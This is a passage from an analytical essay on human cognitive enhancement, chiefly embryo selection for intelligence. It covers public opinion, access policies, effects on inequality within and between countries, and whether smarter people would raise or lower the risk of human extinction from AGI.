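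Opinions are also unsettled. In a second sample of 192 people, approval was 28 percentage points lower among those who saw a list of possible problems at the start than among those who saw it at the end (Medical Xpress, 2024). Most of the difference came from more people being unsure, and outright disapproval rose only slightly. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a medical review, similarly warns that the high approval rates may reflect first impressions.

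Another part of the Oxford study suggests how use could grow anyway. The researchers showed 732 other Americans information about pairs of embryos and asked them to choose. A raised chance of low IQ made people 32 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, compared with 40 points for heart disease. These effects were slightly larger among 623 people in China. So a couple who would never order an intelligence score might still act on one that arrived with their disease report. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge that the clean format made the predictions look better than they are.

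Opposition is strong in some groups. In November 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, surveyed 1,100 Americans with the polling company YouGov. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025) reports that four in five had at least some concerns about embryo screening and few wanted to use it. For each kind of screening, respondents could say that they were glad it existed and would use it, that it should be legal but they wouldn't use it, or that it should be illegal. The Federalist's *4 In 5 Americans Are ‘Concerned’ About Silicon Valley’s Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme* (2025) reports that most Trump voters wanted to outlaw screening for intelligence, while most Harris voters would allow it but not use it. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates published in January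 2026, 55% opposed polygenic screening and 20.5% supported it.

### How slowly a population changes

Even very popular embryo methods would take decades to affect the workforce. Suppose that half of all babies were enhanced from today, that every year had the same number of births, and that nobody died before 65. For the first 20 years, nobody of working age, here 20 to 65, would be enhanced. After that, until year 65, the share would be

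**share of working-age people enhanced = share of births × (years since the start − 20) ÷ 45**

After 40 years this is 0.5 × 20/45, or about 22%. All of them would be under 40, so they would hold few of the most senior jobs. The share would reach half only after 65 years.

Assuming that use starts at half of all births is very optimistic. If it rose steadily from nothing to half of births over 30 years, only about 7% of working-age people would be enhanced after 40 years. If every American couple that now uses IVF selected for intelligence, and nobody else did, that share would be 1.2%.

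An adult method could spread much faster than an embryo method because people of every age could use it at once. If it spread as quickly as mobile phones did after 2000, more than half of working-age people could have it within ten years. People who couldn't afford it at first could buy it when the price fell, whereas if an embryo method stayed expensive for ten years, most of the 36 million Americans born in that time would never be able to have it. But access to an adult method could also become concentrated sooner, because an army or a company could enhance its own staff within months. If the treatment needed regular doses, the supplier could also cut people off.

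### Policies that would change access

Public provision would probably widen access the most. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009), by Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, describes literacy as an extremely valuable cognitive enhancement that public programmes have helped to spread. Embryo selection would be harder to provide. If half of America's 3.6 million annual births used Nucleus's test and one cheap round of IVF, the cost would be about $45 billion a year, a little under 1% of national health spending, and many couples would need more than one round. Clinics would also have to produce about 19 times as many IVF babies as they do now, so a public programme would have to ration places for years.

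Subsidies cost less but reach fewer people. A subsidy for the test alone mainly helps couples who are already having IVF. Because IQ predictions have only two main sellers, those companies would probably raise prices and keep some of the money. Capping the price of Herasight's standard test at $5,000 would avoid that increase and lower the total cost with one cheap round of IVF from $65,000 to $20,000. The company could still cover the cost of each extra calculation, but it might stop improving the score or leave the market.

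Compulsory licensing lets other firms make a product without its owner's permission. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose a new international body that could authorise it, country by country, when high prices keep an innovation from spreading and this causes or prolongs serious injustice. The body would first warn the company privately, then publicly. If prices stayed high, it could authorise licences lasting from one to ten years and pay the owner a "fair price" between nothing and full monopoly profits. Companies might lower their prices in response to the threat alone. One suggested design has a 32-member assembly, with eight each from rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovative firms. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups.

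The proposal suits a patented pill better than embryo selection. Anyone with the formula can make a pill, but a patent licence wouldn't give a competitor Herasight's unpublished methods or the data behind them, or reduce the cost of egg collection. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane accept that some innovations spread slowly because they have little value, so the body they propose would act only on evidence that licensing would remove the obstacle. That evidence might be easy to find for a drug for adults that clearly worked.

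They are sceptical of bans because nobody can reliably predict an innovation's effects, and because research that one country prohibits tends to move to another, as happened with gene therapy and embryonic stem cells. Brown wants Congress to ban or limit the sale or advertising of tests that predict an embryo's intelligence or appearance. An American ban on sales would also cut off many foreign customers, such as the British patients who now send their data to the United States, but a company could do the same calculations in another country. Brown also suggests requiring clinics that receive federal money to prohibit screening for traits unrelated to health, which would leave the service to clinics that take none. Limits on advertising would mostly affect people who might otherwise first learn about embryos' IQ scores from a subway advertisement, since couples in Silicon Valley can hear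 about them from friends.

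## Effects on inequality

People fear that augmentation could create several kinds of inequality, including unequal access. Even when everyone has access, outcomes can be unequal in ability, income or jobs. Parents may also pass an advantage on to their children, which makes the inequality hereditary. And people lose equal standing if others stop treating them as fellow citizens with the same rights and claim to respect.

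One of these inequalities can occur without the others. If a government gave every couple free embryo selection with five embryos, access would be equal, but the polygenic scores used to select embryos predict less well for people of African ancestry. By Herasight's figures, the programme would create a gap of about 2 IQ points between children of European descent and African American children. Political rights can also be equal when incomes are not, since a surgeon and a cleaner each have one vote.

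### The fear of a hereditary elite

The best-known account of where unequal access might lead is *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998), in which a Princeton geneticist imagines the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry genes designed in laboratories and control the economy and the media. The other nine-tenths, the "Naturals", do low-paid work and send their children to poor state schools. The two groups seldom marry, and 90% of the few mixed couples are infertile. Scientists in the story predict that the groups will be separate species by the end of the millennium.

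Without the fictional detail, the argument runs as follows:

1. Genetic enhancement stays too expensive for most families.
2. Its gains are large, and children inherit them.
3. Each generation adds new gains to the inherited ones.
4. Enhanced people mostly marry each other.
5. No government can stop the practice.
6. So the enhanced become a hereditary class, and eventually a species.

Beliefnet's *the dawn of a second human species* (2000) reports that Silver expected the technology to remain expensive for the foreseeable future. He makes a fair case that governments could not stop it. A nuclear weapon costs billions and requires materials that states control, whereas anyone with enough money could run a genetic clinic as a small business in any country that allowed it.

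The prediction about species is much weaker. Silver points out that breeders turned grey wolves into poodles and St Bernards within about a hundred generations, but those dogs can still breed with each other and with wolves. Embryo selection gives even less reason to expect that groups of people would become unable to interbreed, because selected children carry the same variants as everyone else in slightly different proportions. Laboratory-made genes or chromosomes might eventually create such a barrier, but a hereditary class would be bad even if its members could still have children with everyone else.

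In 2002 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried about what would happen to political rights if people could breed "some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". According to *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar, 2025), he argued that human rights depend on human nature, which depends on genes, so changing the genes puts the rights at risk. Bognar, a philosopher at Stockholm University, rejects the idea that genes define a human essence. It is also hard to see how the argument could apply to embryo selection, since the parents could have conceived the same child by chance. And democracies already give equal votes to people whose IQs differ by 50 points or more.

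*Economic Inequality and Human Enhancement Technology* (Swindells, 2014) describes Fukuyama's concern that people base political equality on a belief in natural equality. Enhanced people might stop believing in natural equality, whether or not that belief was ever a good foundation for rights. Ruling groups have often denied other people's equality because of much smaller differences, or imaginary ones.

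Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, consider Silver's two-class society far-fetched. If people can choose among many enhancements, they argue, society will contain a continuum from the unmodified to the heavily modified. They add that societies already contain groups that could come into conflict but often don't, such as tall and short people, or men and women. The example of men and women is a poor one, because men excluded women from voting and most professions for centuries. The continuum argument is stronger, but it depends on many families being able to afford a moderate amount of enhancement.

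### What a family could accumulate

How far an enhanced group could pull ahead depends mainly on whom its members have children with. Suppose that selection adds 7 IQ points in every generation, which is the average gain Nucleus claims with ten embryos. Suppose also that genetic effects simply add up, so that a child inherits the average of its parents' leads, and that the gain from selection stays constant. Then

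**child's lead = average of the parents' leads + 7**

| Generation | Lead if users marry only each other | Lead if every child has one unenhanced parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 28 | 13.1 |
| Limit | none | 14 |

In the right-hand column, each generation loses half of the previous generation's lead and adds 7 points. The loss would equal the gain at 14 points, so the lead never passes that level. Real couples fall somewhere between the columns, since partners' IQs correlate at about 0.4. If an enhanced person's partner had on average 40% of the same lead, the group would be 15.3 points ahead after three generations and would never get much past 23.

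Intermarriage would also dissolve the group. If 1% of a generation were enhanced, and each had two enhanced children with an unenhanced partner, those children would make up 2% of the next generation. With continued doubling, everyone would be enhanced within seven generations. Silver's elite can therefore last only if its members refuse to marry outsiders, and in his story GenRich parents put heavy pressure on their children to do so. Outsiders who do marry in must also be unable to get their children enhanced.

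These assumptions make the gap look larger, because Nucleus's 7-point figure ignores failed embryo transfers. With a gain of 3 points per generation, a closed group would be 9 points ahead after three generations, or about ninety years, and the lead of a group that always married out would stay below 6. Repeated selection within a small group would also use up its genetic variation. But better methods could raise the gain. A method that added 45 points would create a larger gap in one generation than a closed group gaining 7 points per generation would build in six.

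A gap in average IQ between enhanced and unenhanced people would matter most at the top of the range. If the enhanced group had a 7-point lead and both groups had the usual spread of scores, a randomly chosen enhanced person would outscore a randomly chosen unenhanced one only 63% of the time. With a 21-point lead, this would rise to 84%. But if a tenth of the population were enhanced, they would make up about a third of people with IQs of 145 or above with a 7-point lead, and about four-fifths with a 21-point lead. Even weak augmentation, if few people had it, could therefore change who holds power long before the two groups seemed different in everyday life. That would matter for equal standing, and it could concentrate power enough to endanger humanity's survival.

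### Positional goods and externalities

Whether other people should mind depends partly on how the enhanced use their ability. A positional good is valuable to its owner only to the extent that they have more of it than others. *Human Genetic Enhancements* (Bostrom, 2003) uses height as an example. Taller men tend to earn more, so parents might reasonably pay for an extra inch or two, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off and the money would be wasted. Health is different because people benefit from being healthy no matter how healthy their neighbours are.

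An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than the user. Each purchase of a positional good harms others by lowering their rank. Health benefits others, because a person who doesn't catch a disease can't pass it on.

Intelligence is partly a positional good, meaning that some of its value comes from being smarter than other people. If a brighter applicant takes the last place at a medical school, the rejected applicant loses a career, but the patients may get a better doctor. Bostrom adds that most people would like to be a bit smarter even if it didn't change their rank, and that others benefit from a clever person's conversation and the taxes they pay. He would encourage and subsidise enhancements that benefit both the user and, on balance, everyone else. He would not encourage purely positional enhancements, and might use a progressive consumption tax to discourage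 spending on them. He admits that the net effect of any particular enhancement is difficult to work out.

Researchers can't tell from the usual earnings data whether a higher IQ raises a person's pay by helping them produce more or only by helping them beat rivals to better-paid jobs. To find out, they would have to see what happens when a whole population becomes more intelligent.

Some writers think enhancing some people's intelligence would greatly benefit others. A good has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people have it. Literacy is the standard example, since writing is of little use if nobody else can read. In *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement*, Anomaly and Johnson report an argument by Anomaly and the economist Garett Jones that intelligence also has network effects, because groups of smarter people tend to form less corrupt and more cooperative societies. Anomaly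 now works for Herasight, which gives him a commercial interest in the conclusion. Higher intelligence may also not be the cause, since honest governments run better schools and health services, which raise test scores. Inventions are firmer evidence of wide benefits. Antibiotics, for example, have helped far more people than were passed over for the laboratory job that Alexander Fleming held.

How much of the benefit of intelligence comes from outranking others probably differs by occupation. Most of it does when people compete for a fixed number of places, such as seats on a country's highest court, but much less does in medical research. The balance also depends on how many people have access to augmentation. If only a few do, they keep a competitive advantage that leaves everyone else worse off. With wide access, these advantages largely cancel out, leaving the benefits that don't depend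 on rank.

### Two games

Wide access could therefore mean that everyone pays for enhancement and nobody gains. *Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar, 2012) uses two simple games to show when this would happen. In each game, two families each decide whether to enhance a child. The table shows what family A gets in each case, and family B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the families do | Payoff to A in the arms race | Payoff to A in Hawk-Dove |
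|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 1 | ½ |
| Only A enhances | 2 | 1 |
| Only B enhances | −1 | 0 |
| Both enhance | 0 | (1 − *c*) ÷ 2 |

The arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Family A does better by enhancing whether family B refrains (2 instead of 1) or enhances (0 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both enhance and get 0, although each would have had 1 if neither had enhanced. Poorer families suffer more, because the money they spent to keep up was worth more to them.

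Defenders of enhancement often reply that parents already buy advantages such as private tutors. Bognar agrees that advantages are not worse for being genetic, but says that this gives no reason to allow a method that greatly widens inequality without compensating benefits. Another common reply is that intelligence has benefits that don't depend on rank. He accepts this too, but says these benefits would have to outweigh the harm. He concludes that neither the positional objection nor the replies to it can settle the matter before anyone knows what the technology does.

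In the Hawk-Dove game, *c* stands for the social harm when both families enhance, such as fiercer competition or a loss of solidarity. If *c* is negative, enhancement has net social benefits and everybody gains. If *c* is between 0 and 1, the game becomes the arms race again. If *c* is above 1, each family wants to enhance only if the other doesn't. When many people play this game in random pairs, the share who enhance settles at 1/*c*. Half the population enhances if *c* is 2, and a tenth, as in Silver's story, if *c* is 10. Bognar expects the better-off to be the ones who enhance, because they can more easily take the risk.

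So an elite could form even if everyone started equal. When people are paired at random, this outcome is self-defeating as well as unequal, though Bognar describes it as unequal and not self-defeating. When *c* is 2, for example, the average payoff is a quarter, half of what people would get if nobody enhanced. The game shows how high social costs could produce inequality, but no one has measured *c* for intelligence or even established whether it is positive.

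A ban would prevent both bad outcomes if people obeyed it. Defenders of enhancement object that this is levelling down, making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Bognar answers that unequal enhancement does harm those left out, because it lowers their chances of getting jobs and positions. That is a good answer to the extent that the value of intelligence lies in having more of it than others. But Anomaly and Johnson argue that a ban could itself widen the gap, since only rich people could pay black-market prices or go abroad.

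### The enhanced rat race

Equal access might not prevent an arms race between generations. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, compares enhancement to buying a phone when a better one will be on sale within months. Phone owners can upgrade, but a person selected or edited as an embryo has to live with the technology of that year, and some brain implants may also be hard to replace because surgery leaves scar tissue. If the methods improve quickly, each group of young adults will be more capable than the one before and will outcompete it. Free enhancement for every embryo wouldn't prevent this, because it couldn't improve people who have already been born.

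Sparrow, a philosopher, calls the result an "enhanced rat race". People now spend twenty or thirty years at their peak relative to others, and he imagines this shrinking to two or three years in their early twenties. They would work frantically during those years and then spend decades losing ground, envying younger people and regretting that they were born too soon. Parents would still enhance their children, because an unenhanced child would do even worse. Sparrow suggests that people could therefore rationally prefer a world where nobody had the option.

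Inequality between cohorts is still a problem even if each cohort is more intelligent than it would otherwise have been. Sparrow accepts that longer life and greater intelligence are good in themselves, and that older people might benefit from the wealth and inventions of the young. But he doubts that the rich would share enough of their wealth, and he thinks that once people have met their basic needs, they care at least as much about their rank as about what they own. Economists still dispute whether rank matters that much to happiness.

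His argument requires technology that improves at roughly the pace of consumer electronics. He concedes that if people had three or four decades before younger rivals overtook them, the result might be acceptably close to ordinary ageing. Embryo selection has so far improved much more slowly than phones. The estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos rose from about 3 IQ points in 2019 to the 7 that Nucleus claimed in 2026. At that rate, people ten years younger would lead by nearly 6 points, and one of them would outscore a randomly chosen older person about 61% of the time. That is about twice the pace of the Flynn effect, which did not make older people obsolete. The rate also can't continue for long, because even a perfect genetic score could predict only so much. His argument would be stronger for a sequence of rapidly improving methods of strong augmentation.

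The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects to this whole line of reasoning in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, which answers a later version of Sparrow's argument. He imagines that gene editing lets one generation live to 160 and the next to 320. He says he would be furious if a government had denied him the extra 80 years to spare him from envying people who got 240 extra. He thinks regret and envy are avoidable, and that governments could reduce them with policy, for example by forbidding couples to keep embryos frozen for long periods. Then a child born now could not complain that his parents should have waited ten years, because if they had waited, they would have had a different child.

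Savulescu's example is persuasive for long life, which is valuable regardless of how long other people live. It is less persuasive for intelligence, where some of the benefit comes from being ahead of other people. It also addresses envy better than job loss, since someone who loses her job to a more capable 25-year-old is harmed even if she feels no envy. Still, the objection identifies a drawback of Sparrow's proposed ban, which would deny every generation the benefits that don't depend on being ahead of other people.

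### When everyone has access and some refuse

Inequality from enhancement is hardest for a theory of justice to address when everyone has access. Bognar's 2025 paper assumes that enhancements are safe, effective, affordable, voluntary and supported by a liberal government, but that many citizens distrust governments, companies and scientists. Bognar compares these citizens to people who refused mRNA Covid vaccines partly because they thought the vaccines would alter their genes. In this scenario, families that accept enhancement prosper, while those that refuse it become, over generations, an underclass with full legal rights but much worse prospects.

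Americans' views on screening embryos for intelligence already divide along party lines. If use of screening split the same way, the children of one party's supporters could have higher average cognitive ability than the children of the other's.

Bognar asks whether the state would owe the unenhanced anything. The philosopher John Rawls allowed economic inequalities that benefit the worst-off, provided that people with equal talent and effort have equal chances. Enhanced people might well make everyone richer, but the unenhanced could no longer compete with them on equal terms. Luck egalitarians consider a disadvantage unjust if it comes from a person's circumstances, but not if it comes from their choices. Refusing enhancement looks like a choice, though growing up in a community that distrusts science is a circumstance. Bognar tentatively concludes that under these theories the state would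 have no duty to reduce the inequality, a conclusion he finds disturbing.

Bognar reaches this conclusion too quickly. Genetic enhancement happens before birth, so when parents refuse it, their child bears the disadvantage. Bostrom had already pointed out that such children would have fewer opportunities through no fault of their own. A luck egalitarian should therefore regard their disadvantage as a circumstance and favour compensating them, even if their parents deserve nothing. Bognar's conclusion fits a treatment for adults much better.

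Relational egalitarians care less about who has what than about whether people can treat each other as equals, so they would object if the enhanced came to dominate the unenhanced. Bognar thinks this leaves a liberal state with a dilemma, because restricting enhancement favours the moral views of people who reject it, while allowing it may let a hierarchy form. Once everyone has access, the remaining harm is therefore mainly a loss of standing, and even that isn't certain. Bognar notes that the unenhanced might end up with more power than the enhanced, since politicians could exploit their resentment and a large underclass has a lot of votes in a democracy.

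### How augmentation could narrow gaps

All of these arguments start from today's distribution of ability, but nobody chose that distribution or earned a place in it. Full siblings who share a home and schools differ by about 12 IQ points on average, largely because they inherited different genes by chance. Savulescu argues that societies could use enhancement to correct this natural inequality, though how well that would work depends on the method.

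Bostrom and Roache argue that biomedical enhancements tend to help people with low ability most, because it is easier to correct a specific fault in a brain than to improve one that already works well. Swindells attributes a similar argument to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who also thinks that enhancements could be cheaper than educational programmes. In some studies of adults, stimulants and AI assistants have helped weaker performers more than strong ones, which gives the argument some support. But it doesn't apply to embryo selection, because the gain doesn't depend on the parents' ability.

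Universal embryo selection would narrow the IQ distribution for another reason. A couple who choose the best of ten embryos avoid the lowest-scoring ones, so their possible children vary less. If every couple did this with a score as accurate as Nucleus claims, the standard deviation of IQ would fall from 15 points to about 14.5. That counts against Bognar's claim that an enhancement everyone adopts cannot by itself reduce inequality, though the effect is very small. Scores are more accurate for some ancestries than others, and older women have fewer embryos to choose from, both of which would counteract this narrowing.

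Preventing severe genetic conditions would do more for the worst off. Bostrom expected this to come first, because curing a disease caused by one faulty gene is simpler than improving a trait that depends on thousands. He thought it could have "a major leveling effect" on people's opportunities and quality of life. Clinics have offered tests for single-gene diseases for decades, but many families can't afford IVF, so the leveling has been incomplete.

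Iodised salt is the best historical example of an enhancement that reduced inequality. A lack of iodine in pregnancy harms a child's developing brain, and in the early twentieth century it was common in parts of the United States far from the sea. Companies began selling iodised salt there in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil used the assignments of wartime army recruits to estimate in 2017 that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. Better-nourished people gained little or nothing. The salt cost almost nothing extra and most families didn't have to make a decision to get it, so it narrowed the gap without anyone restraining the people at the top.

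Public provision of more expensive methods could also help. Swindells argues that governments should treat enhancement like schooling and fund it for everyone, because its benefits grow as more people have it and a national contract would lower prices. Bognar, too, would often rather extend access than limit it, but he warns that wider access can come late. From the early eighteenth century, new medical knowledge let European aristocrats live longer while most people saw no benefit. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family were living 12.5 years longer on average than the general population. Public health measures raised everyone's life expectancy only after many decades, and by then the rich had better medicine again. If augmentation follows the same pattern, a free basic version would leave poor families better off than they are now but still behind rich ones.

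### Inequality between countries

A government can subsidise enhancement only for its own citizens, and the first generation of augmentation would not reach most countries. If half of all American babies came from selected embryos, which would be very wide access by any national standard, they would make up about 1.4% of the world's births. Nucleus's test and one cheap round of IVF cost more than ten times Kenya's annual income per person, and the test's score would probably be less accurate there.

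Some of the benefits would cross borders. A vaccine invented by enhanced researchers in Boston would work in Nairobi, and Swindells gives the example of penicillin, which was once prohibitively expensive and now costs a few cents a dose. Bostrom counts higher taxes among the benefits to others, but these stay in the country that collects them, as does most of the gain from better courts and government. Competition would also harm poorer countries, because their firms would face more capable rivals abroad and some of their best workers might emigrate to join those rivals.

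Not all rich countries would gain. Germany and the United Kingdom forbid embryo selection for intelligence, and Swindells argues that countries with such bans would fall behind countries without them. Those governments face little pressure for now, because selection adds only a few IQ points and the gains take twenty years to reach the workforce. Strong augmentation would make it much harder for one country to keep its ban, creating an arms race between countries like the one between families.

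According to Swindells, Buchanan rejects the idea that nobody should have an enhancement until everyone can. Nobody asked literate countries to stop teaching children to read until others caught up. The comparison is fair, but a poor country can teach reading with local teachers and cheap books, while embryo selection needs embryologists, sequencing machines and large genetic studies of the country's own population. The history of life expectancy suggests that gaps can narrow when the methods are cheap enough to spread to poor countries. In 2012, Bognar put the difference between the richest and least developed countries at 40 years. It is now closer to 30 on recent United Nations estimates, largely because of vaccines, mosquito nets and HIV drugs that aid programmes helped to pay for. The nearest equivalents for intelligence are iodised salt and the removal of lead from paint and fuel, and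 children in poor countries have the most to gain from both.

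## Whether smarter people would lower the risk of extinction

TsviBT asks whether more intelligence would raise or lower the risk from AGI, assuming that anyone who wants augmentation can have it. He wrote one essay on why the risk would fall, then another listing every reason he could think of why it might rise. He doesn't believe many of these reasons as he states them, but he says that some give him "real pause".

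### Narrow targets and single attempts

The case that smarter people would lower the risk starts from the idea that doing harm takes less understanding than doing good. TsviBT writes that anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Similarly, making a pile of nuclear fuel melt down is easier than drawing usable energy from it. If good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, extra brainpower should help more with the good ones.

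He thinks the difference is greatest for problems that allow only one attempt. People trying to build AGI can fail a hundred times and learn from each failure, because a system that falls short of AGI doesn't kill everyone. Trial and error therefore helps them, but not the people trying to make AGI safe, who would have to get the theory right beforehand, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue.

Some evidence suggests that intelligence improves foresight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. The volunteers scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the public, and the most accurate scored higher than about 80%. Ability seems to have helped, but it can't explain most of the gap between good forecasters and the best. The forecasters also learned within months whether they had been right, and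 people facing a problem they can attempt only once don't get that feedback.

TsviBT also argues that the world lacks ideas more than money. Nobody knows how to align AGI, or how to convince nearly everyone not to build it for a century, and more money doesn't supply the missing ideas.

Smarter developers might also see the danger for themselves. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, and TsviBT thinks smarter people would find it harder to ignore where their work was heading, much as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He accepts that smart people can believe what suits them, but he expects this to get harder as a danger becomes more vivid. If many people who were clearly smarter than today's researchers warned against AGI, those researchers would also find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance.

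The claim that smarter people would lower the risk of extinction is the weakest part of the case. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have found that intelligence has very little relation to how much people favour their own side when judging evidence. Some of the most eminent AI researchers also disagree about the danger. Of the three who shared computing's Turing Award for 2018, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while Yann LeCun dismisses the idea.

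The argument from narrow targets also has a gap, because the surgeon's knife and the nuclear fuel already exist and AGI does not. If building AGI takes ideas that people still lack, smarter people would gain the dangerous ability to build it along with the knowledge of how to use it safely.

### The reversal test

TsviBT also offers what he calls, not quite seriously, a three-line proof. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. It would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. So raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

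The argument applies a method from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) for detecting status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one of the paper's examples, researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers the same six combinations of reliability and price. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

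The test is to ask someone who thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse whether lowering it would make things better. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most points on a curve are not local optima, so they need to explain why they think the present level is one. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the way things are.

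TsviBT gives a possible reason in his later essay. Laws, professional norms and habits of public debate have developed around people of present ability, and so has whatever capacity society has to control dangerous technology. A rapid change in ability could weaken that capacity. Present intelligence would then be a local optimum because so much else had adjusted to it, even if the level was not especially good in itself.

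Bostrom and Ord call this kind of objection the argument from transition costs. They reply that society would go through the transition once but keep the benefits permanently. They also propose a double reversal test, in which a poison in the water supply is about to slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and nearly everyone would agree to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Almost nobody would add new poison to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in that case, it is hard to see why raising it by the same amount today would be bad.

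The double test works well against a vague unease about change but less well against the risk of extinction, because a society that dies out during the transition never gets the permanent benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year and that augmentation would eventually halve it, but that two decades of upheaval would first raise it to 0.5%. The upheaval would add about 6 percentage points of risk. After that, each year's risk would be 0.1 points lower than without augmentation, so offsetting the added risk would take another 60 years. A small, gradual rise in intelligence might cause no upheaval at all, so the test is a better argument for adding 5 IQ points than for adding 45. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, since an optimum is more likely to lie within a wide interval than a narrow one.

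The first line of TsviBT's proof is also open to doubt. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long humans have survived, that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Anyone who thinks the total risk is much higher must believe that most of it comes from things people make, and less intelligent people would take longer to make them. They would also take longer to solve alignment, but they would have more time to do it. Someone could therefore answer that lower intelligence would be safer, and so pass the reversal test without favouring the status quo. This answer considers only extinction, and hardly anyone would want to give up the medicine and science that lower intelligence would take away.

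### Where the extra talent would go

TsviBT's most detailed worry in the later essay is that augmented people would mostly speed up the wrong research. He divides work on making AI more capable into "Red" and "Blue". Red research means applying ideas that already work on an enormous scale, while Blue research means looking for new ideas, often with only an ordinary computer. Augmentation would speed up Blue research more because it depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since there is no huge data centre to inspect. Red research depends more on chips and money, but it offers high pay and status and has kept attracting talented people who have heard the warnings.

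Alignment research may benefit less than capabilities research from the same added talent. Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether a change has improved their system, combine it with other improvements, and divide the work among many people. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the AGI that worries them. Their new ideas often show that an approach won't work, and each newcomer has to understand those dead ends before looking anywhere useful. TsviBT compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where mathematicians have shown that whole families of proof cannot succeed. Alignment also requires patience, humility and a readiness to find flaws in one's own reasoning, which IQ measures poorly. He concludes that alignment would gain mainly from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research would also gain from many somewhat abler ones.

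If so, widespread weak augmentation, the only genetic kind on sale, might help the wrong side more. But a small rise in the average increases the number of people at the top by the largest proportion. If everyone gained 5 IQ points, the number of people above 130 would roughly double, and the number above 160 would nearly quadruple.

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally would not help, because they would still finish in the same order. Suppose that, at the present pace of research, AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60. If augmentation doubles the pace of both, AGI arrives in 15 years, with alignment still unsolved. Alignment would be solved first only if its pace rose by more than twice as much as the pace of capabilities research. That could happen if progress towards AGI depended mainly on chips and electricity, which a few thousand geniuses could do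 little to speed up. It would be much less likely if AGI still needed a conceptual breakthrough.

TsviBT's general reply is that a society which sends its brightest people into dangerous work has a serious problem, and that solving it will take more brainpower. This is plausible over a century, but over a decade or two, augmented people would have to fix the incentives before being drawn into dangerous work themselves. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who say that society turns ability into harm but don't work on fixing it, though their argument could be sound even if he is right about them.

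A commenter on the later essay supposed that he had an IQ of 145 and estimated that about 11 million people have a higher one. He wrote that almost none of them work on the risk from AI, and named the mathematician Terence Tao as one who does not. Ten years ago, he said, one could say that they had never thought about AI, but he now concludes that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. On his view, augmentation would do little about humanity's main weakness and might create new strategic problems. Others in the discussion questioned the 11 million figure, and revised estimates ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million.

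TsviBT has used 3,000 as a rough size for the field of AI safety, which is about one person in 2.7 million worldwide. If most of those people have IQs above 145, the rate among people that able is between 1 in 300 and 1 in 4,000, at least several hundred times higher. Ability evidently makes people much more likely to do this work, if only because the work is technical. But it also makes them more likely to work on AI capabilities, where there are far more jobs. If there were ten times as many very able people, and what attracts them to each field did not change, both groups would be ten times as large.

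TsviBT said he was still thinking the question through. He expected to conclude that augmentation was still very valuable, but that it was also very valuable to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to improve the culture in which augmented children would grow up. This is a substantial concession, because it makes the benefit depend on changes that augmentation doesn't bring about by itself.

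### Slower persuasion and unusual minds

The public could restrain AGI research by law or by disapproval, however talented the researchers were. But TsviBT suspects that augmentation would speed up persuasion less than research. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but they need time and legwork, and their audience needs time to take it in. Most of that audience is already adult, so a genetic method would not help them think faster. If research accelerated and regulation did not, control might fail quite suddenly, as it can when a new way of evading tax or copying films spreads faster than the authorities can respond. Quarrels over augmentation itself could also distract governments or set them against one another.

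In his earlier essay, he replies that nobody knows how to keep a ban on AGI in force for a hundred years, so regulation needs new ideas too. Smarter people could plausibly invent, for example, a cheap way to verify that a data centre is not training a forbidden system, which would make a treaty easier to agree. They could do much less to speed up the parliaments that would have to pass a ban.

TsviBT also worries that society would be bad at guiding people unlike any it has raised before. Parents and teachers might fail to pass on their values, to understand what these people were doing, or to notice when they were lying or mistaken. Early adopters might be unusually reckless or scornful of rules and raise their children to be the same. Persecution could make the children bitter. A large early group might form a close community whose members made the same mistakes and were too impressed with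 one another to notice them.

He had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from similar material. He suspects that some gifted children turn to AI because school stifles them, other children bully them, and they come to prefer projects that need nobody's cooperation. If there were many more children like them, they would have friends and might put their hopes in other people. He calls this quite speculative, and says the share of such children who end up in AI for these reasons could be 4% or 40%.

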